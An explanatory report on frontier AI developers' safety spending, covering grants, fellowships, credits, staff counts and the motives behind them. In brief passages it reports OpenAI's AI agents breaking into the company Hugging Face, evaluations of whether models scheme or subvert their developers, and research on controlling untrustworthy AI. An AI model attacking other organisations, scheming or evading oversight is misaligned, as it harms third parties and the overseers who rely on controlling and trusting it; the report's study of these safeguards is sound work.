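# Why AI developers fund outside safety research and employ safety teams

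## What does a developer pay for, and how could anyone tell why?

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier developers earn money by selling access to their models, and they also pay for safety work, meaning research, testing and engineering intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a bank, or it might act against the wishes of the people running it. Developers employ safety teams whose main job is this work. They also support external safety research, done by outside researchers at universities, charities and small research firms.

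Much of the work is called alignment. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 press release, describes it as steering advanced AI systems to "reliably act as we intend them to". A model that reliably does what its users intend is both safer and a better product, so an accountant could record the same month of engineering as either safety work or product development. People in the field disagree about where safety work ends.

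In 2025 OpenAI launched gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it run) anyone can download. Someone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, that is, training it further on material of their own choosing. OpenAI's staff therefore fine-tuned the model themselves to estimate the worst that a malicious user could get out of it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), they wanted to know whether it could reach "High" capability, a level on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities, in areas such as biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review it instead of repeating it. Over several weeks OpenAI sent the reviewers records of the test runs and details of the method. They recommended changes,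 and OpenAI adopted some and explained why it rejected the others.

In the second example, a developer works with a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. In November 2026 Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them, agreed to place six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, lists the four claims they will check: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that hard testing does not draw out such behaviour, that the models have not tried it during OpenAI's own use of them, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, but it may include what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo can establish it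 independently.

### The forms of spending

The two main costs of safety work inside a company are salaries and computing time, and outsiders can see neither clearly. OpenAI put safety and research under a single vice-president in July 2026, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). A month later it broke up the group that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe, according to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026). The reorganisation alone doesn't show whether OpenAI now does less safety work or the same people are doing the same work under a different manager. Computing time is even harder to see. A safety experiment uses chips that could have trained the next model or served paying customers, and nobody outside the company knows how much those other uses would have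 been worth.

The simplest way for a developer to fund outside research is a cash grant. In November 2026 OpenAI promised money to a research network on AI and children, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reported that the researchers keep control of their conclusions and may publish negative results. A developer can also pay into a fund shared with governments and charities, where somebody else picks the projects. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is backed by OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, along with public research agencies and philanthropic funds. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the total and said that its money had no influence on the selection. Contributions to a shared fund can still be tied to particular projects, though. The Canadian research institute CIFAR also joined, and *CIFAR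 commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported four new Canadian projects alongside its contribution.

Some developers pay outside researchers through fellowships. OpenAI (2026), in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship*, offered them a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor for about five months in return for a paper, benchmark or dataset, but no access to the company's internal systems. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, lists a similar programme at Anthropic and broader research placements at Google, and notes that fellows typically have no authority over what a company releases.

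Developers give much of their help in kind, as computing credits, access to models, or staff time. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a July 2024 post, listed what each company had provided. Anthropic had given some researchers $1,000 or more in credits for its API, the interface through which programs call a model. Google DeepMind had released the weights of its smaller Gemma models, and OpenAI had let a few safety researchers use GPT-4 before its launch. For Microsoft and xAI, the post listed "Nothing". Microsoft now backs the Alignment Project, so its entry is out of date, but the post is still a good guide to what a developer can give. Outside researchers value some of these things more than money, because they cannot buy an unreleased model or a version with its refusals removed.

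OpenAI offers all its third-party evaluators compensation in cash, API credits or both. It says that payment never depends on the result and that some evaluators decline it. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use "significant free tokens" from the companies. Tokens are the fragments of text by which developers measure and bill the use of a model. So even an evaluator with a strict rule about money depends on developers for part of what it needs.

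### Six motives, and the people who hold them

The easiest reason to understand for paying is that alignment research makes products more valuable. Customers want models that do as they are told, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" when he welcomed OpenAI's and Microsoft's contributions to the Alignment Project. On this view, alignment research is long-term product development. The work of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, fits this description well. Goodfire signed an agreement with OpenAI in the same week as Apollo. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training for debugging as well as alignment, and their main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

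A developer's reputation for safety can differ from the quality of its safety work, because businesses choosing a supplier and investors afraid of a scandal usually cannot inspect the work and have to rely on the company's name. OpenAI's 2025 account of external testing lists trust in its evaluations and safeguards among the aims of that testing. Funding safety work can also help a developer recruit safety researchers, who are scarce. Waters describes companies competing for them with pay and computing resources, and OpenAI presented its fellowship partly as a way to develop "the next generation of talent". Some researchers may refuse to work for a developer that does no safety work. A desire for standing among other researchers is harder to document but plausible, since the people who run AI laboratories read one another's papers and care who wrote the good ones.

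A developer may also spend to meet a commitment it has already made to a government, or in the hope that lawmakers will see no need for a binding rule. OpenAI said its agreements with Apollo, Goodfire and two other evaluators supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Finally, a developer may spend out of concern about the danger itself, since some of the people who build AI systems think the systems could do enormous damage and want to prevent it.

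These motives can coexist, and economists have found the same mix in older industries. In a paper on corporate social responsibility that they completed in 2009, Bénabou and Tirole distinguish companies that take a longer view of their own interests, companies that do good on behalf of stakeholders who want it done, and insiders who direct corporate money to philanthropy. A developer's safety budget can reflect all three at once. Reliable products and fewer lawsuits are profitable in the long run. Employees who worry about AI may want their employer to act on that worry for them, and a founder who fears the technology may decide that the company will fund safety work.

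OpenAI's founders, staff, board members and investors each have some say over the budget and want different things, so no one person's motives explain why the company funds safety work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees from its safety and alignment teams, two of whom had helped to investigate how the company's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face that summer. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three say the company punished them for speaking out on safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says that they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it agrees with their recommendations on outside evaluation. The public evidence does not show which account is right. On either account, OpenAI's safety effort included people who wanted close contact with outside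 researchers and managers who put more weight on confidentiality.

OpenAI's founders do not agree about one another's motives either. Elon Musk, one of those founders, sued the company in 2024 for betraying its nonprofit mission. At the trial in May 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk presented himself as the defender of the original safety mission, and Altman replied that Musk had wanted profit and control. The jurors also heard extracts from the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Brockman had asked himself "What will take me to $1B?", as Atkins reported in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (2026). The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said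 that he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The journal entry is rare evidence because Brockman did not write it for an audience, but it shows only what one founder wanted on one day, and he may also have wanted AI to be safe.

A selfish motive does not spoil the work either. Outside reviewers improved the method of the gpt-oss experiment, and they improved it just as much whether OpenAI invited them out of worry or for show. METR's measurements do not become less accurate because a developer gave it tokens in the hope of good publicity. Motives matter because they govern whether the money continues when the public loses interest, which dangers get studied, and who wins when a safety team wants three more weeks of testing and the sales staff have a release date to meet.

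### Why a stated reason proves little

Developers explain some of their funding well. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced its grant to the Alignment Project in February 2026, argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can pursue theoretical ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". It argues that these ideas will matter most if the methods now favoured stop working as models improve.

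A company with quite different motives would also have published this argument, sensible as it is. A statement is evidence for a motive only to the extent that a company with that motive is more likely to make it than a company with other motives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company whose leaders fear the technology would publish such a statement 95 times in 100, and one whose leaders only want good press would do so 90 times in 100. Reading the statement then multiplies the odds in favour of fear by 95/90, or about 1.06. A reader who thought fear was 50 per cent likely should raise that to a little above 51 per cent.

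A promise is more informative, because people can later compare it with what the company did. After Anthropic committed to admitting independent evaluators, Altman promised in September 2026 that they would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compared that promise with the terms that followed in November. Critics told NPR that the assessors had narrow assignments and could not see the company's internal messages. Apollo's terms also required it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company had not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. That may prove true, but anyone who had judged OpenAI's intentions by the September promise would have expected more than the company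 delivered.

### What each motive predicts

A better method is to ask, for each possible motive, what a company would do if that were its only one, and then look for behaviour that would differ between motives. The entries below are deductions of this kind, not findings.

| If the only motive were | Visible or hidden? | Spending rises when | Topics it favours | If safety work conflicts with a launch |
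|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product value | Mostly hidden in ordinary engineering | Customers complain, or the company enters a market that demands reliability | Following instructions, reliability, misuse that hurts customers | Delay if customers would suffer; launch if the harm would fall on others |
| Reputation with customers and investors | Highly visible | A scandal breaks, or the company needs to raise money | Dangers the public already knows, such as harm to children | Delay if blame would be swift and public; otherwise launch |
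| Recruiting | Visible to researchers above all | Rivals bid for the same people | Whatever good researchers want to work on | Launch, unless valued staff would resign |
| Status among peers | Visible as papers, talks and shared tools | Rivals win credit for their publications | New problems that make good papers | Launch; the paper can come later |
| Regulation | Visible to officials | A bill, lawsuit or inquiry threatens | Tests and audits that a law might require | Delay if officials would notice and act; otherwise launch |
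| Concern about the danger | Partly hidden, since unpublicised work also lowers risk | Models grow more capable or internal tests go badly, even if the public knows nothing of it | The most severe dangers, with or without a customer for the answer | Delay or alter the launch at real cost, unless the leaders think that a less careful rival would gain |

Real cases, such as the two OpenAI grants, rarely fit a single row. The Alignment Project supports work in fields such as computational complexity theory and cryptography. Few customers will notice a theorem in complexity theory, so the topic suggests concern or status. However, the announcement came at an international AI summit and included quotations from ministers, as a company seeking reputation or goodwill in government would want. The child-safety grant looks like a bid for reputation, because parents readily understand the topic and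 OpenAI announced the grant alongside its signing of a charter at the Paris Peace Forum. But a company that wanted only praise would have some reason to avoid paying for negative findings, unless it judged that nobody would believe research that wasn't free to report them.

Timing is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. The Hugging Face break-in became public in the summer of 2026, and Altman made his promise in September. The evaluators signed in November, the same week that California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". The lawsuit cannot explain a promise Altman made two months earlier, although fear of legal action might. The same sequence could also have come from worry about regulators, worry about customers, or alarm among staff who had just watched their own agents attack another firm. To tell these motives apart, an outsider would need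 to know whether spending rose before the news came out.

The visibility column is biased. Unpublicised work would best distinguish concern about safety from a wish for good press, but it is also the work outsiders are least likely to find. The public record therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, the share of their spending that companies do for an audience.

Conflicts with a launch ought to be the most informative, because the company has to give something up. They would be decisive if not for the exception in the last row of the table. Altman relied on a similar idea in his testimony, that developing AI safely takes more money than a charity can raise. Leaders who sincerely believe they must stay near the front to make AI safe will launch in many cases where leaders who care only about revenue would too. The evidence then has to come from smaller things, such as whether the company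 shortened the testing, changed the model after the testers objected, and kept to conditions it had set for itself before it knew what it would have to give up to meet them.

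## How much do developers give to outside researchers, and on what terms?

Developers usually state the amount when they announce a grant, so support for outside researchers is the easiest part of their safety spending to count. The sums are small compared with the companies' revenue. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, or about three hours of its revenue, and this was the largest gift traceable to a single company in the research funds described here. Press releases contain larger figures, but many of those are combined totals from several donors or include a company's own services, valued at the price a customer would pay.

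### Who pays, and who picks the projects

OpenAI's first big grant programme was part of its Superalignment project, which aimed to learn how to control AI systems more capable than people. The company had also promised the project a fifth of its computing power. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the company offered $10 million in 2023 in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living expenses and half for computing and research. OpenAI welcomed people who had never worked on alignment, but it listed the problems it most wanted them to study, such as how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. Its own researchers were working on the same problems, so the grants added people working on the company's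 existing agenda.

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists. The four companies had also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, but an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. According to the Forum's April 2024 announcement, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the first money went to researchers the fund had approached, and the fund would pay only for research on deployed versions of models. Under that rule, researchers can find a fault in a product, but too late to affect the decision to release it.

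The association has managed the fund directly since Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. This creates a conflict of interest, because the donors' own association administers grants for independent research on the donors' models. The latest grants don't suggest that it avoids research that could reflect badly on them, though. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. One was Apollo Research, for tools that detect scheming (a model secretly pursuing aims of its own) from an AI agent's outward behaviour. Others study whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm.

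A developer has least say over its money when it pays into a fund that someone else runs. For the Alignment Project, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives might control AI systems, and Stanford researchers who want to make the results of training easier to predict. OpenAI said its gift would fund more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted, which typically receive £50,000 to £1 million each. Developers can still advise the project. The UK government lists a Google DeepMind scientist on the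 project's advisory board, although Google is not among the donors.

Google DeepMind put money into research on how large numbers of AI agents behave when they negotiate and trade with one another. In June 2026 it announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences (one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies), the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA, supported by Google's charitable arm. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) argues that most safety tests examine one model in isolation and so miss dangers that appear only when many interact. The partners asked for simulated marketplaces for studying such agents, research on how networks of them fail, and ways to monitor them after release. The maximum grant is $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier, according to *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, a notice from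 the University at Albany to its researchers.

Other large companies' giving is harder to determine. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* reports that Microsoft and Meta support outside work on responsible AI through academic partnerships, grants and residencies, but it gives no amounts. Neither Meta nor xAI appears on the published donor lists of the AI Safety Fund or the Alignment Project.

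Fellowships come with closer supervision than grants. Anthropic matches fellows with mentors and projects that fit its research priorities, and it can later hire the good ones. It pays each fellow $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the stipend at a little over $65,000 for the four months. With another $60,000 for computing, each fellow costs Anthropic about $125,000, not counting the time of the employees who act as mentors. Fellows work mostly with open models and public APIs, so they get little privileged access. Anthropic says that more than 80 per cent of earlier fellows produced papers.

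OpenAI's first safety fellows started in September 2026 and will finish in February 2027. They can work alongside other researchers at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. OpenAI left the size of the stipend to the application form and did not announce how many fellows it would take, so readers can't work out the programme's cost from the announcement.

Some grants provide no cash. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that had recently released open-weight models, offered safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) suggests topics including whether anyone can build safeguards that survive later fine-tuning, and whether training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it behave badly elsewhere. Researchers need to fine-tune models to answer either question,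 so the credits suit the work, but they cannot be used to hire an assistant. The answers would also be useful to the company, which has to decide what to release openly.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owned about 26 per cent of OpenAI in late 2025, works on a much larger scale. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, computer security, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares and rights to shares, but its grants do not come out of the company budget that pays for chips and salaries. They are therefore better evidence of how OpenAI's owners use their wealth than of what the company is willing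 to give up.

The table lists these programmes by date, along with two smaller OpenAI grants. The last column shows each one's progress as of the latest report from its donor or administrator.

| Date | Programme | Donors | Amount | Form | Who selects | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI, Eric Schmidt | $10m | Cash | OpenAI | Offered; total paid not stated |
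| October 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, philanthropists | Over $10m | Cash | Meridian Institute; the Frontier Model Forum since 2025 | Two rounds paid; over $5m to the December 2025 group |
| July 2025, enlarged February 2026 | Alignment Project | OpenAI ($7.5m), Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, public bodies, philanthropists | Over £27m | Cash, optional computing | AI Security Institute and expert reviewers | 60 projects chosen; second round planned |
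| 2026 groups | Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic | About $125,000 each | Stipend, computing budget | Anthropic | Several groups a year |
| 2026 | AI resilience grants | OpenAI Foundation | Over $130m | Grants | OpenAI Foundation | Being finalised |
| June 2026 | Multi-agent safety call | Google DeepMind, Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA | Up to $10m | Grants | Joint call; judges not named | Awards due autumn 2026 |
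| August 2026 | Economic opportunity and resilience | OpenAI | $1m, plus up to $1m in credits | Cash and API credits | OpenAI | 14 projects chosen |
| August 2026 | Safety research grants | Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 each | Credits | Thinking Machines Lab | Call opened |
| September 2026 | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Not stated | Stipend, API credits | OpenAI | Runs to February 2027 |
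| November 2026 | AI and children | OpenAI | $2m | Cash | OpenAI chose the network | Pledged |

### Why the column of amounts cannot simply be added up

The announced sizes of the Fast Grants, the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and Google DeepMind's call total about $66 million, if £27 million is worth $36 million. Of that, only OpenAI's $7.5 million is a published gift from a single developer. The rest combines money from companies, governments and philanthropists, and the announcements do not give each group's share.

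Eric Schmidt or one of his philanthropies helped pay for all four. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claimed that at least half of that programme's money came from Schmidt Futures, another of his organisations. OpenAI mentioned the partnership in its announcement but didn't give each partner's share. If the commenter was right, OpenAI paid at most $5 million of the $10 million total.

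Subtraction sometimes gives an upper limit on a developer's contribution. The Alignment Project grew by £12 million in February 2026, when six new backers joined, and £5.6 million of that came from OpenAI. If the new backers supplied the whole increase, Microsoft and the other four gave £6.4 million between them, so Microsoft gave less than that. No similar calculation is possible for Anthropic or Amazon Web Services, which were among the original donors.

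Donors also announce money long before they spend it. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, when its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). In December 2026 a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million. Zaremba mentions $25 billion for resilience and medical research together "in the years ahead". Any of these numbers could accurately describe the Foundation's giving, but none is a figure for safety research.

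Counting the OpenAI Foundation's general giving as safety funding can greatly inflate the total. In October 2026 the Foundation gave $50 million to 163 community organisations, which its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes as providing local services, arts and journalism. Counting all of the company's own August programme would also inflate the total, though by less. OpenAI chose 14 projects from more than 400 proposals, some about AI safety and others about how workers and regions can share in the gains from AI. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reported that one winner, at Yonsei University in South Korea, will use AI to analyse parliamentary records and judge how well the legislature supervises the government. That research may be worthwhile, but it does not address safety problems such as models deceiving their operators.

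Anthropic's fellowship has also expanded beyond safety. Built In lists five streams: safety, security, economics and policy, machine learning systems, and reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results. Work in the last two could make models safer or just more capable. A careful count would include only the safety and security fellows, but that requires knowing how many people are in each stream.

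General science grants are easier to exclude. In October 2026 Google offered up to 200 European scientists access to its models and $3 million in computing credits for work such as forecasting extreme weather, according to UA.News' *Google to give 200 European scientists access to frontier models*. Developers give safety researchers the same kind of help, but for a different purpose.

### What $50,000 of credits costs

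Credits are hard to value because the donor sets the price of what it gives away. Suppose that Thinking Machines gives a researcher $50,000 of Tinker credits and that it earns a gross margin of 60 per cent on Tinker, so that 60 cents of each dollar of sales remain after the cost of running the service. The 60 per cent is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic. The gift then costs the company

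$50,000 × (1 − 0.60) = $20,000.

The company can truthfully announce $50,000 in credits, because a paying customer would have spent that much on them, but providing them would cost the company $20,000. If the researcher used only half of the credits before they expired, the cost would fall to $10,000.

Even $20,000 might be wrong, because the cost of the credits depends on how busy the company's chips are. When chips would otherwise stand idle, the extra work costs little more than the electricity. When every chip is in use, the company has to turn away a customer to serve the researcher. It then loses the whole $50,000 sale and saves nothing on running costs, because the chips run either way.

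Researchers may also value the credits differently. If a laboratory receives $50,000 in Tinker credits and had already budgeted that much for Tinker, it can spend the money on something else. A laboratory that would have spent only $10,000 of its own money can run more experiments, but it would probably prefer a cheque for $30,000. A count based on list prices also leaves out help that has no price, such as early access to an unreleased model.

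At the same assumed margin, OpenAI's August programme, with $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, would cost the company at most $1.4 million if it had chips to spare. The cost of computing for Anthropic's fellows depends on where they spend their budget. Anthropic pays the full amount when they use an outside cloud provider, but only the running costs when they use its own model, Claude.

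Companies don't always separate cash from compute and model access when they announce how much they are giving. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million to help mathematicians adapt to AI, through a Simons Foundation programme. According to company statements reproduced in NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026), Anthropic's $5 million consists of "funding, compute, and Claude access", while OpenAI promised $5 million in funding and said it would also provide model access and computing. If both companies keep their word, OpenAI will have given more.

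The same problem appears on a far larger scale in computer security. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help water utilities, power-grid operators, community banks and others defend themselves against attacks that use AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes the commitment as subsidised access to OpenAI's tools, with training and technical support. The $1 billion could be the full price of those services or only the discount, and the cost to OpenAI depends greatly on which. The commitment also funds protection rather than research. Counting it with the research grants would make OpenAI's support for outside scientists look more than a hundred times as large as its Alignment Project gift.

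### Three hours of revenue

OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project is the best one to compare with a developer's revenue, because the company published the amount and gave it in cash. Around the time of the gift, OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) was a little over $20 billion, a figure that Sherwood News attributed to the company's finance chief. The gift was about 0.04 per cent of that, or about three and a quarter hours of revenue.

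OpenAI's quarterly revenue had reached about $10 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that rate, the same $7.5 million equals about an hour and forty minutes of revenue. The ratio fell because the company grew, not because it became less generous, which is a good reason to date the revenue figure in any such comparison.

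OpenAI also had no surplus revenue to give away. Its adjusted operating loss that quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its sales. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing a report in The Information, says the company was on course to spend $45 billion more than it took in that year. The gift equals about an hour and a half of that shortfall. A company able to lose $45 billion in a year can find another $7.5 million without cancelling anything, though a defender of OpenAI could call even a small donation generous because a company losing money is giving away its investors' capital.

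The gift was too small to test OpenAI's priorities, because the company did not have to delay a model or give up a data centre to make it. The ratio does not measure the quality of the research or OpenAI's internal spending on safety, which could be many times larger. It also does not show what share of revenue a developer ought to give.

OpenAI's gift looks larger to the researchers it funds than it does beside the company's revenue. It supplied nearly half of the Alignment Project's new money in February 2026. If the project divided its £27 million evenly among 60 projects, each would receive £450,000, and OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 of them.

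Developers who are told that 0.04 per cent is too little can reasonably reply that outside groups can absorb only so much money. Good alignment researchers are scarce, newcomers need experienced supervisors, and proposals take time to review. The AI Safety Fund, for example, asked for proposals in late 2024 and announced the winners about a year later, in December 2025. Doubling a donation to a fund like that might only have increased the number of proposals waiting for review.

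The Alignment Project turned down more than nine in ten applicants, but that does not answer this reply, because grants attract weak proposals and nobody outside the review knows how many of the rejected ones were good. The 41 that reached the shortlist and failed are better evidence, since the institute's staff had already judged them worth developing. Funding all 41 at the usual maximum of £1 million each would have cost about $55 million, or one day of OpenAI's revenue at the annual rate of $20 billion. Reviewers may have had sound reasons to reject many of them. Still, OpenAI said its money would increase the number of vetted projects the fund could support, which means the fund lacked money as well as good ideas.

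Established organisations can use larger sums than the typical project grant. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. That grant is about as large as the entire Alignment Project. The argument that the field could not absorb more money is much stronger against a hundredfold increase in OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI would have given $750 million, which is less than 4 per cent of its revenue at the time but about twenty times the size of the Alignment Project, and there may not be enough trained researchers to spend that much well in a year.

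## How is a developer's own safety effort counted?

In early 2026 Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the leading AI developers how many of their staff worked on safety, and they declined to tell her. Outsiders have to judge how much safety work a company does from visible evidence such as job titles, research papers and vacancies. Counts of the same company's safety staff can differ by a factor of three, mostly because people disagree about whom to include.

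### Counting people

Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to look for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It found 373 people, 119 of them at Anthropic, according to her column, which Mint carried in March 2026. They made up at most about 3.4 per cent of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000.

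Glass.ai used a broad definition of safety staff. It included people who align models with human values, keep them secure, or try to stop them from sending users into psychosis. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bug hunters are often outsiders, so including them can make a company's safety staff look larger than it is. But the search probably missed people too, because many engineers at these companies have the title "member of technical staff", and Glass.ai could identify those who work on safety only from other information online.

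OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again declined to supply better ones. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind called its own team extensive. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of its people whose main job is reducing AI risks, and that safety is part of the work of all its key teams. That objection would be true whether a company had 200 safety staff or 1,000. Still, Anthropic's point about its teams is reasonable, because an engineer who builds the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents may belong to a product team and never mention safety on LinkedIn.

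Headcount is also a poor measure of influence. Olson points out that one person wrote most of the constitution that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. She treats this as a sign of neglect, but that person may have affected Claude's behaviour more than dozens of colleagues did. Similarly, about a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of the work on protein folding that won its chief executive a Nobel prize.

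A September 2025 count of the whole field produced much lower numbers for the companies. It estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety worldwide, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical group included 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. If those figures are right, the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50, had more technical safety researchers than any of the three.

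Readers of the count found the company figures implausibly small, and its compiler agreed that they could be too low. He had estimated how many people each company would need to do the research it had published and planned. He included only teams that worked full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so he left out anyone who spent only half the week on safety. The count had a similar problem with universities. It listed 10 people at one academic group, but a member of that group put the number at about 18.

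The two counts can't show whether safety teams grew between September 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's figure rose from 40 to 119, but some or all of that increase could come from Glass.ai's broader definition.

### Three answers for one company

Anthropic's share of safety staff depends heavily on the definition. To calculate the share, an outsider also needs the size of its workforce, which can be estimated from the prospectus it published before selling shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the latest twelve months. Dividing one by the other gives

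$33 billion ÷ $6.6 million = 5,000 employees.

The true number should be somewhat higher, since twelve months of revenue is more than nine, but 5,000 is close enough to compare definitions.

| Who counts as safety staff | FTEs | Share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the 2025 field count) | 40 | 0.8% |
| Everyone whom Glass.ai linked to safety work | 119 | 2.4% |
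| Glass.ai's 119, plus 5% of everyone else's working time | 363 | 7.3% |

If safety is part of everybody's job, as Anthropic objects, a fair count should include some of everybody's time. The last row therefore adds 5 per cent of the time of the other 4,881 employees. The 5 per cent is invented, and amounts to two hours in a 40-hour week. This adds 244 FTEs, twice as many as Glass.ai found. The share is then nine times as large as in the first row, although the employees' work is the same.

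If a company includes a product engineer's two hours on safety in its total for safety work, it should also leave out the hours that a safety researcher spends fixing a product. Otherwise, it will overstate its effort.

These percentages are rough because the dates don't match. The count of 40 researchers is from September 2025 and the count of 119 staff is from March 2026, but the workforce estimate is from the autumn of 2026, after a period of very fast growth. If Anthropic had 2,500 employees in March, Glass.ai's 119 would have been 4.8 per cent of the workforce instead of 2.4. The mismatch doesn't much affect the differences between the rows, because all three use the same workforce estimate.

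The best definition depends on the danger. Someone worried that a future model will escape human control should care most about the narrow group of 40, since few people outside such teams study that problem. Someone worried about fraud or about chatbots that encourage self-harm should want to include the people who build filters and investigate abuse. It is a problem when a company uses the broad number to reassure people about loss of control, which only the narrow group studies.

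### Counting publications

Research papers have dates and titles, so outsiders can follow them over time without the company's help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), published in January, covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Its author gave each title to a Gemini language model, which estimated how likely the work was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted a title as a safety publication if its safety probability was above one half, then fitted a curve to each company's results to estimate how its safety share had changed.

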